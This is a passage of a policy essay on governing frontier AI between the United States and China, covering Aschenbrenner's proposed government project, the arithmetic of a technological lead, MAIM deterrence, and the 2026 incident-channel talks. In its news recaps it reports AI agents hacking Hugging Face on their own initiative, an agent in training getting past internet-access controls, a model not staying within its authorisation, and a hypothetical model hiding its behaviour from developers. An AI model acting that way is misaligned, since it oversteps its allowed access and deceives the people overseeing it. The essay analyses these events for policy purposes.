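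The other members could try to set stricter rules without the United States. They have some leverage, because Dutch and Japanese companies make equipment that every advanced chip factory needs. Using this leverage against the United States would be very risky for countries that depend on American software, parts and military protection, and no government has proposed it. Allies are more likely to apply strict rules to any model sold in their markets, as the EU does. That can delay a release in Europe, but it doesn't control what a company trains or runs inside its own American data centres, where the agents that attacked Hugging Face were working.

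## National projects and the use of a technological lead

If the American government ran frontier AI itself, it could decide what happens inside the data centres that no coalition controls. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the OpenAI team that studied how to control superhuman AI, predicted in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the government would take over this work. He thinks a safety treaty between rivals would collapse while they are racing. He wants the United States to get far ahead, use part of its lead to make the technology safe, and then offer the rest of the world an agreement.

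### Aschenbrenner's Project

In the chapter *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner expects some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. He says his main claim is a prediction rather than a recommendation, though he also argues that no other arrangement would be sane. He foresees roughly this sequence:

1. Something frightens Washington, such as an AI system that hacks critical infrastructure by itself, or the discovery of Chinese spies inside a leading laboratory.
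2. The leading companies merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, perhaps through contracts like those the Pentagon has with Boeing. Congress finds trillions of dollars for chips and power.
3. A few hundred core researchers move to a secure site.
4. The project builds superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, and slows down at critical moments if safety requires it.
5. The United States uses its advantage to stop other countries from building dangerous systems.

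Private companies could develop civilian products once the most dangerous period had passed.

The third step matters most to him, because a thief could erase the lead overnight. *Lock Down the Labs* distinguishes between a model's weights and what he calls algorithmic secrets, the methods that let a developer get more out of the same chips. He thinks the secrets could be worth as much as a computing cluster ten or a hundred times larger. Protecting both would take data centres with no outside connection, guarded like military bases, along with constant monitoring of staff and approval from several people before anyone runs code. He cites a security expert who thought that China could probably still steal the weights from a company that had done everything it could. Getting the chance below 10% would more or less require a government project.

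A technological lead is useful mainly because it gives a project more time. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner writes that having a two-year rather than a two-month lead "could easily make all the difference". With two years, the project could stop for six months to check that its systems were safe, or devote much of its computing power to safety work. He expects that with only two months, both sides would race ahead regardless of warning signs.

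The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes a similar "Plan B" in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*. The US government would build a lead of at least a year without a strong international agreement, then "burn" it by having AI systems do alignment research.

### A treaty offered from strength

Aschenbrenner calls the hope for an early safety treaty "fanciful". If a lead of a few months could decide a war, either side could gain enormously by secretly breaking the treaty, and both would know it. He contrasts this with the arms control of the 1980s, when both superpowers kept thousands of warheads, so a little cheating could not change the balance.

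He would therefore wait until the United States was clearly going to win. The US government would then promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept limits on what it built. Other countries would get a similar offer, which he compares to the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. His plan ends with something close to a worldwide regime, and he disagrees with supporters of such a regime about when to negotiate and from what position.

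Aschenbrenner describes the nuclear precedent as "the only path that's been shown to work", but the dates don't support him well. The Soviet Union refused the Baruch Plan while the United States still had its monopoly on the bomb, which lasted from 1945 to 1949. Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency four years after the first Soviet test. When governments signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads and had helped write the text. The regime worked because two strong rivals both wanted fewer nuclear states. Aschenbrenner could answer that the monopoly was never decisive, since the United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946, and that superintelligence would give the country a much larger advantage, though nobody can test that second claim in advance.

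### The commission's call and Washington's response

Five months after Aschenbrenner's essays, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked for something similar. The first key recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI at least as good as people at every kind of thinking. It suggested giving the government authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and having the defence secretary give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill orders for them before others.

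Neither measure concerns safety, so the commission adopted the race from Aschenbrenner's plan but not the pause. The journalist who writes The Obsolete Newsletter objected that the commission was calling for a militarised race on "threadbare evidence". The commissioners were still promoting the idea the following February, when Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) reported a broad desire in both parties to beat China and little interest in regulating the industry.

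Two years on, Congress has not created the programme, and Washington has mostly encouraged private companies instead. Trump announced the $500 billion Stargate data-centre venture in January 2025, but it is privately owned. In November 2025 he launched the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to speed up scientific research with AI. The commission has turned its attention to supply chains. Its *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, published on 18 November, has a chapter on China's effort to control every layer of AI "from Wafer to Weights".

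Aschenbrenner's forecast has not failed yet, since he allowed until 2028, but the shock he expected may already have happened. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were hacking on their own initiative, much as he had imagined, and the government responded with a voluntary agreement. The response may have been mild because the agents did little damage. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds the predictions about computing and energy more convincing than those about politics, and notes that commercial deals and looser export controls run counter to the tighter security Aschenbrenner expected.

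### How much time a lead buys

The plan depends on a subtraction:

usable time = lead − loss − margin

The loss is the part of the lead that the rival regains by theft or copying. The margin is the part that the leader refuses to use, because it won't risk the rival drawing level. If the loss and the margin together exceed the lead, the leader has no time it can use.

Suppose the loss and the margin are three months each. (Both figures are invented.)

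| Situation | Lead, months | Usable time, months |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's tight race | 2 | 0 |
| A modest lead | 6 | 0 |
| A somewhat larger one | 9 | 3 |
| Aschenbrenner's healthy lead | 24 | 18 |

Increasing the lead from six months to nine would leave some time for safety work instead of none. With the same loss and margin, the extra year or two that Amodei wants for safety work would take a lead of 18 to 30 months.

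Using a lead to slow down instead of stopping doesn't change the total delay. If the rival moves at the leader's normal speed, a leader that slows to three quarters of that speed loses a quarter of a month of lead every month, so three usable months last a year. Researchers get that year to work, but dangerous models arrive only three months later than they would have. If the rival slowed down equally, the lead would not shrink, which is why an agreement with China would be so valuable even to someone who distrusted it.

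The loss is the hardest term to estimate because it covers very different events. One is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. This works only on models that outsiders can query, so a company can prevent most of it by keeping a model to itself. Another is the theft of a model's weights, which removes the lead entirely instead of shortening it by three months. Aschenbrenner's worst case is the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself.

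Some kind of copying already happens on a large scale. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint report in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help to supply the training data. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes the stronger claim that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the frontier laboratories. Outsiders can't check that claim. If it were true, a gap between the two countries' models would be a little surprising, though China would still need chips to use stolen methods.

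### How far ahead the United States is

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. In December 2025, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AISI put the gap between closed models and open ones, whose weights anyone can download, at four to eight months. In May 2026, Anthropic put American systems "at least several months" ahead but acknowledged that such estimates are uncertain. According to DIGITIMES's *Stanford AI report*, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index suggests a closer contest, with Chinese and American models alternating at the top of performance rankings.

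These figures measure different things, and none of them is quite the lead in the formula.

| Estimate | What it compares | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Scores on a combined index of tests | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Models that companies keep to themselves; how far copying produced the scores |
| AISI | Closed models and open ones, using outside data | 4 to 8 months | Chinese models that are not open |
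| Anthropic | American and Chinese frontier models | At least several months | A method that others could repeat |
| Stanford, via DIGITIMES | Positions in performance rankings | The countries take turns at the top | How many months separate the models |

Accounting for some of the omissions would make the lead larger. American companies have held back their strongest models for months, so the gap between the models each country has built could be wider than the gap between the models each has released. Accounting for others would make the lead smaller. Anthropic notes that Chinese companies increasingly keep their best models proprietary, so AISI's comparison with open models may understate what China has. Anthropic also sells models that compete with Chinese ones and has campaigned for tighter export controls, so it isn't a neutral judge.

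The gap in chips is clearer. In its 2026 report, the commission found that American companies still have far more computing power, mainly because of export controls, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026). It also found that Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips remotely in countries such as Malaysia, a practice the Commerce Department has now tried to stop. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. So far, this advantage has given American companies a lead of only months in models.

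Epoch's average seven-month gap leaves one usable month in the formula (7 − 3 − 3). That may count copying twice, since past copying has already shortened the gap Epoch measured. Without the deduction for copying, four months remain. Even the widest gap Epoch found, 14 months, leaves 11 after the margin, which is short of a year. The existing lead could allow a useful delay, but not one as long as Amodei thinks safety work needs.

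This complicates Amodei's wish to limit any American slowdown to the length of the United States' lead over China. He also says that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing that lead. With a lead of several months, developers could have an extra year on his terms only if the lead grew or China slowed down too.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic wants the American lead over China in AI to grow. Its May paper describes two scenarios for 2028, when it expects AI that transforms economies. In the better one, the United States has closed the loopholes in its export controls, disrupted distillation, and sped up the use of AI in democracies, which could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Democracies would then set the rules, and Anthropic thinks safety talks with China would also go best in this scenario. In the other, Washington does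 nothing, Chinese companies catch up with or overtake American ones, and governments can buy excellent tools for automated repression.

With the invented figures for loss and margin, Anthropic's target would leave 6 to 18 months. That would cover Amodei's first year only if at least 12 months were left.

The paper shares Aschenbrenner's reasoning about leads but does not adopt his government project. It also rejects a finish line and expects a continuing contest that could depend on how quickly each country adopts AI. This affects safety, because a leader who expects to win permanently can take plenty of time for it near the end, while one who expects the contest to continue will always want to keep some of its lead.

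Anthropic's best safety argument is that a close race puts pressure on everyone. The company points out that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results by 2025. CAISI, the American testing centre, found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are a reason to worry about a Chinese lead, but they don't show that American companies would use a longer lead to be more careful.

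### Whether leaders spend a lead on safety

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had included a pledge to stop development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

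The change is reasonable, because a company that stops while its rivals continue may only let a less careful one take the lead. But an American laboratory's nearest competitor is usually another American laboratory, perhaps only weeks behind, so the condition will rarely be met. A country can have a seven-month lead even though none of its companies can pause without risking being overtaken by another. This is the best argument for Aschenbrenner's merger, or for the agreement between companies that Amodei now wants.

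Companies have paused work when something went wrong. For two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) meant for its next products, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra*. On 20 September an agent in training got past controls on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would suspend all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. It later shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorisation in internal tests, Reuters reported. Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks in August.

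The pauses show that a leading company will accept some delay. But OpenAI paused only after agents had already escaped control, and it alone decided when to resume. The August pauses lasted weeks, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after it lifted the hold on its largest run. A plan to use a technological lead to pause requires people to stop earlier, when the evidence is still ambiguous and a rival may be gaining.

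The government has asked the companies to do less than they have sometimes done. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force, as NDTV Profit noted. None of its main elements obliges a company to slow down, and Trump had said days earlier that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He promised to appoint someone to oversee the accord, and on 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. Because the accord is voluntary, its overseer can embarrass a company but can't order it to use its lead to slow down.

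The Manhattan Project is the most relevant historical precedent, and it doesn't support Aschenbrenner. The United States began it for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. In late 1944, Allied investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing that the Germans were years behind, yet Los Alamos kept working at full speed. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave because the German threat had gone. The war with Japan continued, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union, which shows how a leading country can find another rival to justify keeping its lead.

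### What secrecy costs

The Manhattan Project is also a test of the claim that governments keep secrets better. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb in 1949 copied the American design. Historians often estimate that spies saved the Soviet Union a year or two, which would mean that without them the American monopoly would have lasted five or six years instead of four. Aschenbrenner admits that the government's record on security is imperfect, and his list of successful espionage includes the theft of 22 million American security-clearance files.

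Tight security slows down the leader as well. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* describes researchers who wait for approval before each experiment and can't use ordinary tools. It also warns that most safety research needs wide access to the strongest models, because people learn about them largely by probing them. A locked-down project would therefore have fewer people able to find problems in its models during the months it had gained for this purpose.

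Aschenbrenner replies that research at 90% of full speed with its secrets intact is better than research at full speed with everything stolen. The comparison depends on how much security slows research and how much of the lead it protects. Over a year, a 10% slowdown reduces the lead by 1.2 months, so if security prevents a loss of three months, the leader gains 1.8 months. If security slows research by a quarter, the slowdown cancels out the three months saved. Security would still be worth having in that case, because it also keeps dangerous models away from terrorists and reckless governments.

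### Who would command it

Aschenbrenner responds to the fear of concentrated power by arguing that somebody will hold it anyway. He would rather trust elected governments, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders than a startup's chief executive. He would involve Congress and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. During the Manhattan Project, by contrast, neither Vice President Truman nor most members of Congress knew about the bomb.

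Aschenbrenner's own account of dictatorship undermines his argument from the checks on power in the United States. He warns that a dictator with superintelligence could command robotic soldiers and police who always obey, ending the risk of coups and popular revolts. Robotic soldiers would also remove one of the American checks, soldiers' refusal of illegal orders, unless their builders had designed them to refuse. A president could then gain much the same power as the dictator, restrained only by the courts and Congress. Aschenbrenner says the government must take charge "regardless of the Administration", so he can't rely on voters having chosen a good one.

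A better design could reduce the danger. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) sets out four priorities and seven safety features for a project under direct government control. The first priority is to keep assessing whether the project is on track to solve alignment. That assessment would need to come from people whose careers do not depend on the project continuing.

### Racing at home and abroad

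A merger would end the race between American companies if every leading laboratory joined, but it might start a worse race with China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution testified to a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use and are not trying to achieve AGI (Chan, 2026). If he is right, an American crash programme could persuade them to pursue it. Some Chinese companies already say they are pursuing AGI, and Aschenbrenner expects China's policymakers to do the same whatever Washington does. But he gives no reason to think a declared American project would not affect when they start.

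Aschenbrenner's argument also requires a lead in AI to bring a very large advantage. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* examines this assumption using Nick Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage", a superiority great enough to allow complete world domination. If a lead gave the United States such an advantage, China would have every reason to fear the project and try to sabotage it. Aschenbrenner expects the temptation to strike first to be "tremendous". If a lead gave only an ordinary military advantage, China would not have to accept the American offer at the end. The plan works best if the lead leaves China too weak to resist but not frightened enough to attack.

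Kannegieter also questioned the assumptions behind Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by 2027 in *AI Timelines and National Security* (August 2024). Progress since then has been fast enough that sceptics can't simply dismiss the date. But if AGI took much longer, a rushed merger would bring the drawbacks of secrecy and central control many years before the benefits.

Other critics think he has misdescribed the threat. They draw on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who studied how great powers responded to dangers to all humanity, including nuclear and biological weapons. Sears (2023) found that governments tended to fail when they treated such a danger mainly as a national security matter, because protecting the nation took priority over protecting everyone. These critics think that by telling officials they must beat China, he makes the race he predicts more likely.

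The argument has force because Aschenbrenner was trying to influence the officials whose behaviour he claimed only to forecast. But it is hard to tell from a handful of cases whether national-security thinking caused the failures or whether governments think that way when their rivals really are dangerous. Such thinking also does not always prevent agreement, since the governments that negotiated the 1963 test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty still regarded each other as enemies.

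## Deterrence and limited agreements between rivals

An American crash programme would give China a reason to sabotage it, which Aschenbrenner counts among the dangers of his plan. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang regard the same incentive as a safeguard in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer.

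### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, named after the mutual assured destruction that has discouraged nuclear powers from attacking each other. Under MAIM, each state holds back from a bid for AI dominance because it expects rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. Rivals would have a motive to do so because a superintelligence could let the state dominate them if it kept control, or endanger everybody if it lost control. They would begin with spying, move on to covert sabotage and open cyberattacks, and physically strike data centres only if those failed.

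Hendrycks and colleagues think the two AI superpowers are already in this situation and only need to recognise it, without "lengthy treaty negotiations". They expect a moratorium to fail because armies want the capabilities it would forbid and nobody could verify it. They also reject the Manhattan Project that the US-China commission wanted, since satellites would spot it and China would act before it was finished. They don't want the standoff to last for decades, and hope fear of sabotage will push governments to open their projects to inspection.

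MAIM is only partly comparable to nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power retaliates after an attack, when it knows what has happened. Under MAIM, a state would have to strike first, in peacetime, based on a forecast of what a rival's project might produce. Governments have not always struck when they had the chance. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq then expanded its secret work on a bomb.

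This kind of deterrence works only if rivals can detect the project in time, can reach it, and agree on which projects justify an attack. If each condition had an independent 80% chance of holding (an illustrative figure), all three would hold only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). A government that expected its rival to race anyway might accept those odds.

### Seeing the project

Hendrycks and colleagues think that spying on most AI companies would be easy. But the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that rivals who watch chips and data centres could miss a breakthrough in methods. A satellite can show how large a data centre is, but not what is running in it. Western governments also failed to grasp the scale of a secret Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, until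 defectors described it. Aschenbrenner's project would be much smaller, needing only a few hundred core researchers.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections as a remedy, since a state that can threaten sabotage can also demand access. They describe AI systems that would examine a rival's code on site and report only whether the facility was building a destabilising model, so no human inspector would learn the facility's secrets. They call this idea speculative, and both governments would have to trust the inspecting system.

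They also want developers to protect their models from terrorists, while relying on rival governments to keep watching the same developers. Both are possible only if security can stop a terrorist group but not a foreign intelligence service. The tightly locked laboratory that Aschenbrenner recommends would be harder to steal from, but Beijing would know less about its work and might attack too early or too late.

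### Reaching it

This condition looks easier to meet. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, and building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. They want rivals to agree not to try to defend their data centres, much as the superpowers agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. That treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew.

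Destroying a data centre achieves much less once the model has been trained, because its owner can keep copies of the weights elsewhere. The United States also has about five times China's share of the computing power in the largest known clusters, so it could lose several sites and still be ahead. An attack big enough to end that lead would look like the start of a war, and American leaders might doubt that Beijing would risk a war.

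### Agreeing on the threshold

"Dominance" is too vague to serve as a threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues offer a more definite one, which they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does first-rate research at 100 times human speed. Even a tenfold overall speed-up would produce a decade of progress in a year. They think a full-speed recursion would probably end in loss of control.

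Companies hand AI research over to AI systems gradually, starting with coding, then experiments, then the choice of what to study. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that such a recursion is an unclear line for rivals to act on and probably comes too late. A rival that waited for proof might have only weeks to act, while one that moved early might attack a laboratory doing ordinary work.

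Hendrycks and colleagues answer that governments should prepare by spelling out in advance how they would escalate, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a wider one. Governments should also put large data centres far from cities and separate everyday AI services from dangerous projects. These steps would make sabotage less likely to start a war, but each side would first have to tell the other what it fears most and where its own limits are. That requires a good deal of the diplomacy that MAIM was supposed to do without. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later defended MAIM against its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025).

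### A version with a part for Europe

A more recent proposal would spread the power to deter among many states, which would address a weakness of the two-power version. Even if neither power tries to build superintelligence, each still gains by letting AI take over its factories, offices and armed forces faster than the other does, so the two keep racing.

The proposal would create an international organisation to hold most of the world's frontier computing power in a few secure sites and coordinate AI development there. At first it would make decisions through a streamlined procedure like that of the European Coal and Steel Community, the forerunner of the EU. Each member would keep its own means of monitoring AI projects and stopping dangerous ones, from shared off-switches to unilateral intervention in extreme cases. The organisation could cut off a state that misused its computing power,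 and member states could stop the organisation if it abused its position.

France, Britain, the EU or any other willing government would first form a coalition open to everyone. They would announce, in deliberately general terms, what kinds of AI project they would act against, hoping to persuade people in Washington and Beijing that racing is self-defeating.

This plan gives middle powers a role that MAIM leaves to two countries, but the threat is hard to believe. France and Britain have nuclear weapons and capable intelligence services, yet Britain's missiles come from the United States, and few would expect either government to sabotage an American laboratory. The plan also ends in something close to a global institution, so a sceptic could raise the usual objections to one. If 30 members each had an off-switch, any one could halt work that the other 29 wanted to continue. Somebody who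 fears AI more than delay might welcome that, though a hostile member could use its switch as a bargaining tool.

### The dialogue agreed in September

Most people who distrust global bodies but would accept an AI deal have in mind one between Washington and Beijing. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, by the former Pentagon official Mark Beall, argues for a narrow agreement based on mutual threat instead of trust. When Beall brought up the nuclear cooperation that followed the Cuban missile crisis, a skeptical Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

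When the United States and China met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign-policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* attributes this difference to their aims. Washington wanted to manage specific risks, while Beijing saw the talks more as a way to stabilize the overall relationship. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

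Trump and Xi discussed a new dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it. On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had just met Vice Premier He Lifeng, said the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Bessent did not explain how the system would work, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Twelve days earlier, three American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models.

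At the Washington summit that followed, both governments announced the dialogue and a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical. The White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised another exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and put the next exchange "in November". Both gave the purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits. The quoted passages don't define "incident".

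On 10 November, Bessent still described the channel as a plan. He said the talks would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). An agreement between the two governments on common pre-release tests would go well beyond the channel, and beyond anything the UN panel may recommend.

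### What the November meeting added

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that Xi called for closer communication and coordination to keep AI under human control, and that officials still had to settle the details of the channel. Trump told NBC that guardrails were a good thing, at least at a minimal level. When a reporter asked what that meant, he said the two leaders had not gone into definitions (B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), citing Reuters).

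The next day Bessent announced something more specific, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi wanted a person to take part in every military decision AI makes, and that neither would let AI launch major military action by itself. This would cover much more than the nuclear decisions that Biden and Xi had discussed. But neither government put it in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI in its account of the meeting but not limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The same article raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. If approving the operation were enough, one person could approve a campaign and leave thousands of targets to software.

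Trump told reporters that the two leaders would adopt "joint guardrails", but added that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*, 2026). Talks in Beijing on 23 and 24 November were about farm trade, product rules and market access (News, *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade*, 2026). So the November meetings produced a spoken understanding on military AI, but no text that either side could hold the other to.

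### Why a warning channel may go unused

The US and Chinese governments now have to decide which AI incidents would lead one to contact the other. Three experts gave different answers in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent that gets into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Taken literally, these answers would lead governments to report different events.

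| Invented event | Triolo: unauthorised access | Chan: serious harm | Sisson: research accident or deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent in training copies files from a ministry's website and damages nothing | Report | Don't report | Report |
| A model hides what it is doing from its developers but reaches nothing outside the laboratory | Don't report | Don't report | Report |
| A commercial agent breaks into a hospital's network by mistake and shuts it down | Report | Report | Unclear, since it is neither research nor deliberate |

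The discovery that a model hides its behaviour could be the most important warning for someone who fears loss of control, but it is also the one a government would have least reason to share. Calling the rival would reveal how capable the model is and how badly its developer had supervised it, and could also give the rival an excuse for sabotage. If the agreement doesn't define what must be reported, the government could stay silent without breaking a promise.

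The two governments may not agree on who causes incidents. Bessent told CNBC that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models, although OpenAI's agents had carried out the best-known attack of the year.

A government also can't report what it does not know. Triolo says each country would first need rules requiring its companies to report serious incidents domestically, and then the two sides would need to agree on a threshold for telling each other. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, but the company did not work out that they were probably responsible until 20 July, so a hotline would not have helped that week. The talks also leave out the companies, which would notice most incidents first. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds, the leaders' support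 will produce "a channel rather than a process".

The United States and the Soviet Union opened a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of certain events, such as an unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon, or unidentified objects on their missile-warning systems. A similar list for AI would be harder to write because nobody can define a dangerous model as clearly as a nuclear explosion. But even a short list would make failing to report a listed event a breach of the agreement. US-China experience suggests that a hotline alone is not enough. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined to take his American counterpart's call.

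### Trade pressure for a mutual slowdown

A warning channel does not limit the pace of AI development. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged both governments to discuss slowing down, arguing that this takes mutual self-interest rather than trust. Beijing is wary because a slowdown could keep it behind the United States.

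In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the law professor Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI development that makes it permanently second. They say the United States should therefore be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a deal that slows both countries. After DeepSeek released its r1 model in January 2025, they had argued that the rational American response was to collaborate rather than race. They still want cooperation, but they now think Washington must apply pressure to get it.

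The threat would work like the trade ban in the Montreal Protocol. Suppose, using invented figures, that a slowdown would cost China $200 billion and the trade restrictions would cost it $500 billion. China would then do better to slow down if it thought there was more than a 40% chance (200 ÷ 500) that Washington would impose the restrictions and keep them in place. It would also have to believe that Washington would lift them once China complied.

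Recent experience suggests that Beijing would consider the chance fairly low. China retaliated so effectively in the 2025 trade war that Trump backed down, according to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*. The restrictions might also hurt China less than Washington hoped. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) attributes the limited effect of earlier trade pressure to mutual dependence and rerouted supply chains. Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it is building its own chip industry, though he thinks that industry is many years behind (Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*).

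Washington can put pressure on China by restricting its access to computing power. On 16 November it moved to restrict foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and it required licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. A government could offer to relax rules like these in return for a slowdown. But Trump may not be able to promise that, because GZERO expects Congress to add further controls to the annual defence bill. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes American policy as being at a crossroads between making deals with China and enforcing controls strictly. Salib's plan needs some of each, since China has little reason to agree if the controls are weakly enforced or if Washington will never lift them.

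The pressure could also come from China. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which an American company, working with the government, builds AI that can do almost all remote work, and China threatens war unless development slows. The two countries reach a mostly one-sided agreement in which China checks that the United States, which has about 80% of the chips, is complying. China may also get the previous generation of American models or a share of the economic gains. This is close to MAIM, with an agreement in place of sabotage, and it shows that a "mutual" arrangement can impose very unequal duties.

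### How long a pause could last

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause agreed between two countries, in which each declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, developers train only in audited clusters, and research is open to view. In the model, both countries gain if both hold back, but racing is also stable because neither gains by slowing down alone.

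The pause becomes harder to police even if nobody cheats, because both countries keep adding chips. In one example, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch up in secret. If it had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months to close the same gap in capability. If every inspection has the same chance of finding a secret project, deterring the follower takes the same number of inspections in either case. Fitting them into 4.4 months instead of 12 means inspecting about 2.7 times as often.

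A deal could avoid this by limiting new chips as well as training, or by increasing inspections on a schedule. Both go far beyond anything the two governments have discussed. Even then, equally capable countries could keep the agreement only if a cheater would need a long lead to win decisively. If a lead of a few weeks were enough, inspectors would be unlikely to detect the cheating in time.

### What a deal between two powers avoids, and what it loses

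An agreement between two governments can avoid some of the four objections to global institutions. It has no posts or voting blocs to capture. Each side can send its own experts instead of waiting for an international inspectorate to be built, although the American testing centre has only a few dozen staff. Gridlock is less likely with two members but still possible. Trump and Xi discussed a dialogue in May, and six months later the incident channel still lacked its details. The Chernobyl notification treaty took six months or less to enter into force.

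Weak rules remain the main problem, because the less willing of the two governments still limits how strict they can be. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked on the National Security Council, said the modest results of the September summit may already be near the most the relationship allows. How much a stricter agreement would achieve also depends on whether China would comply, which is disputed.

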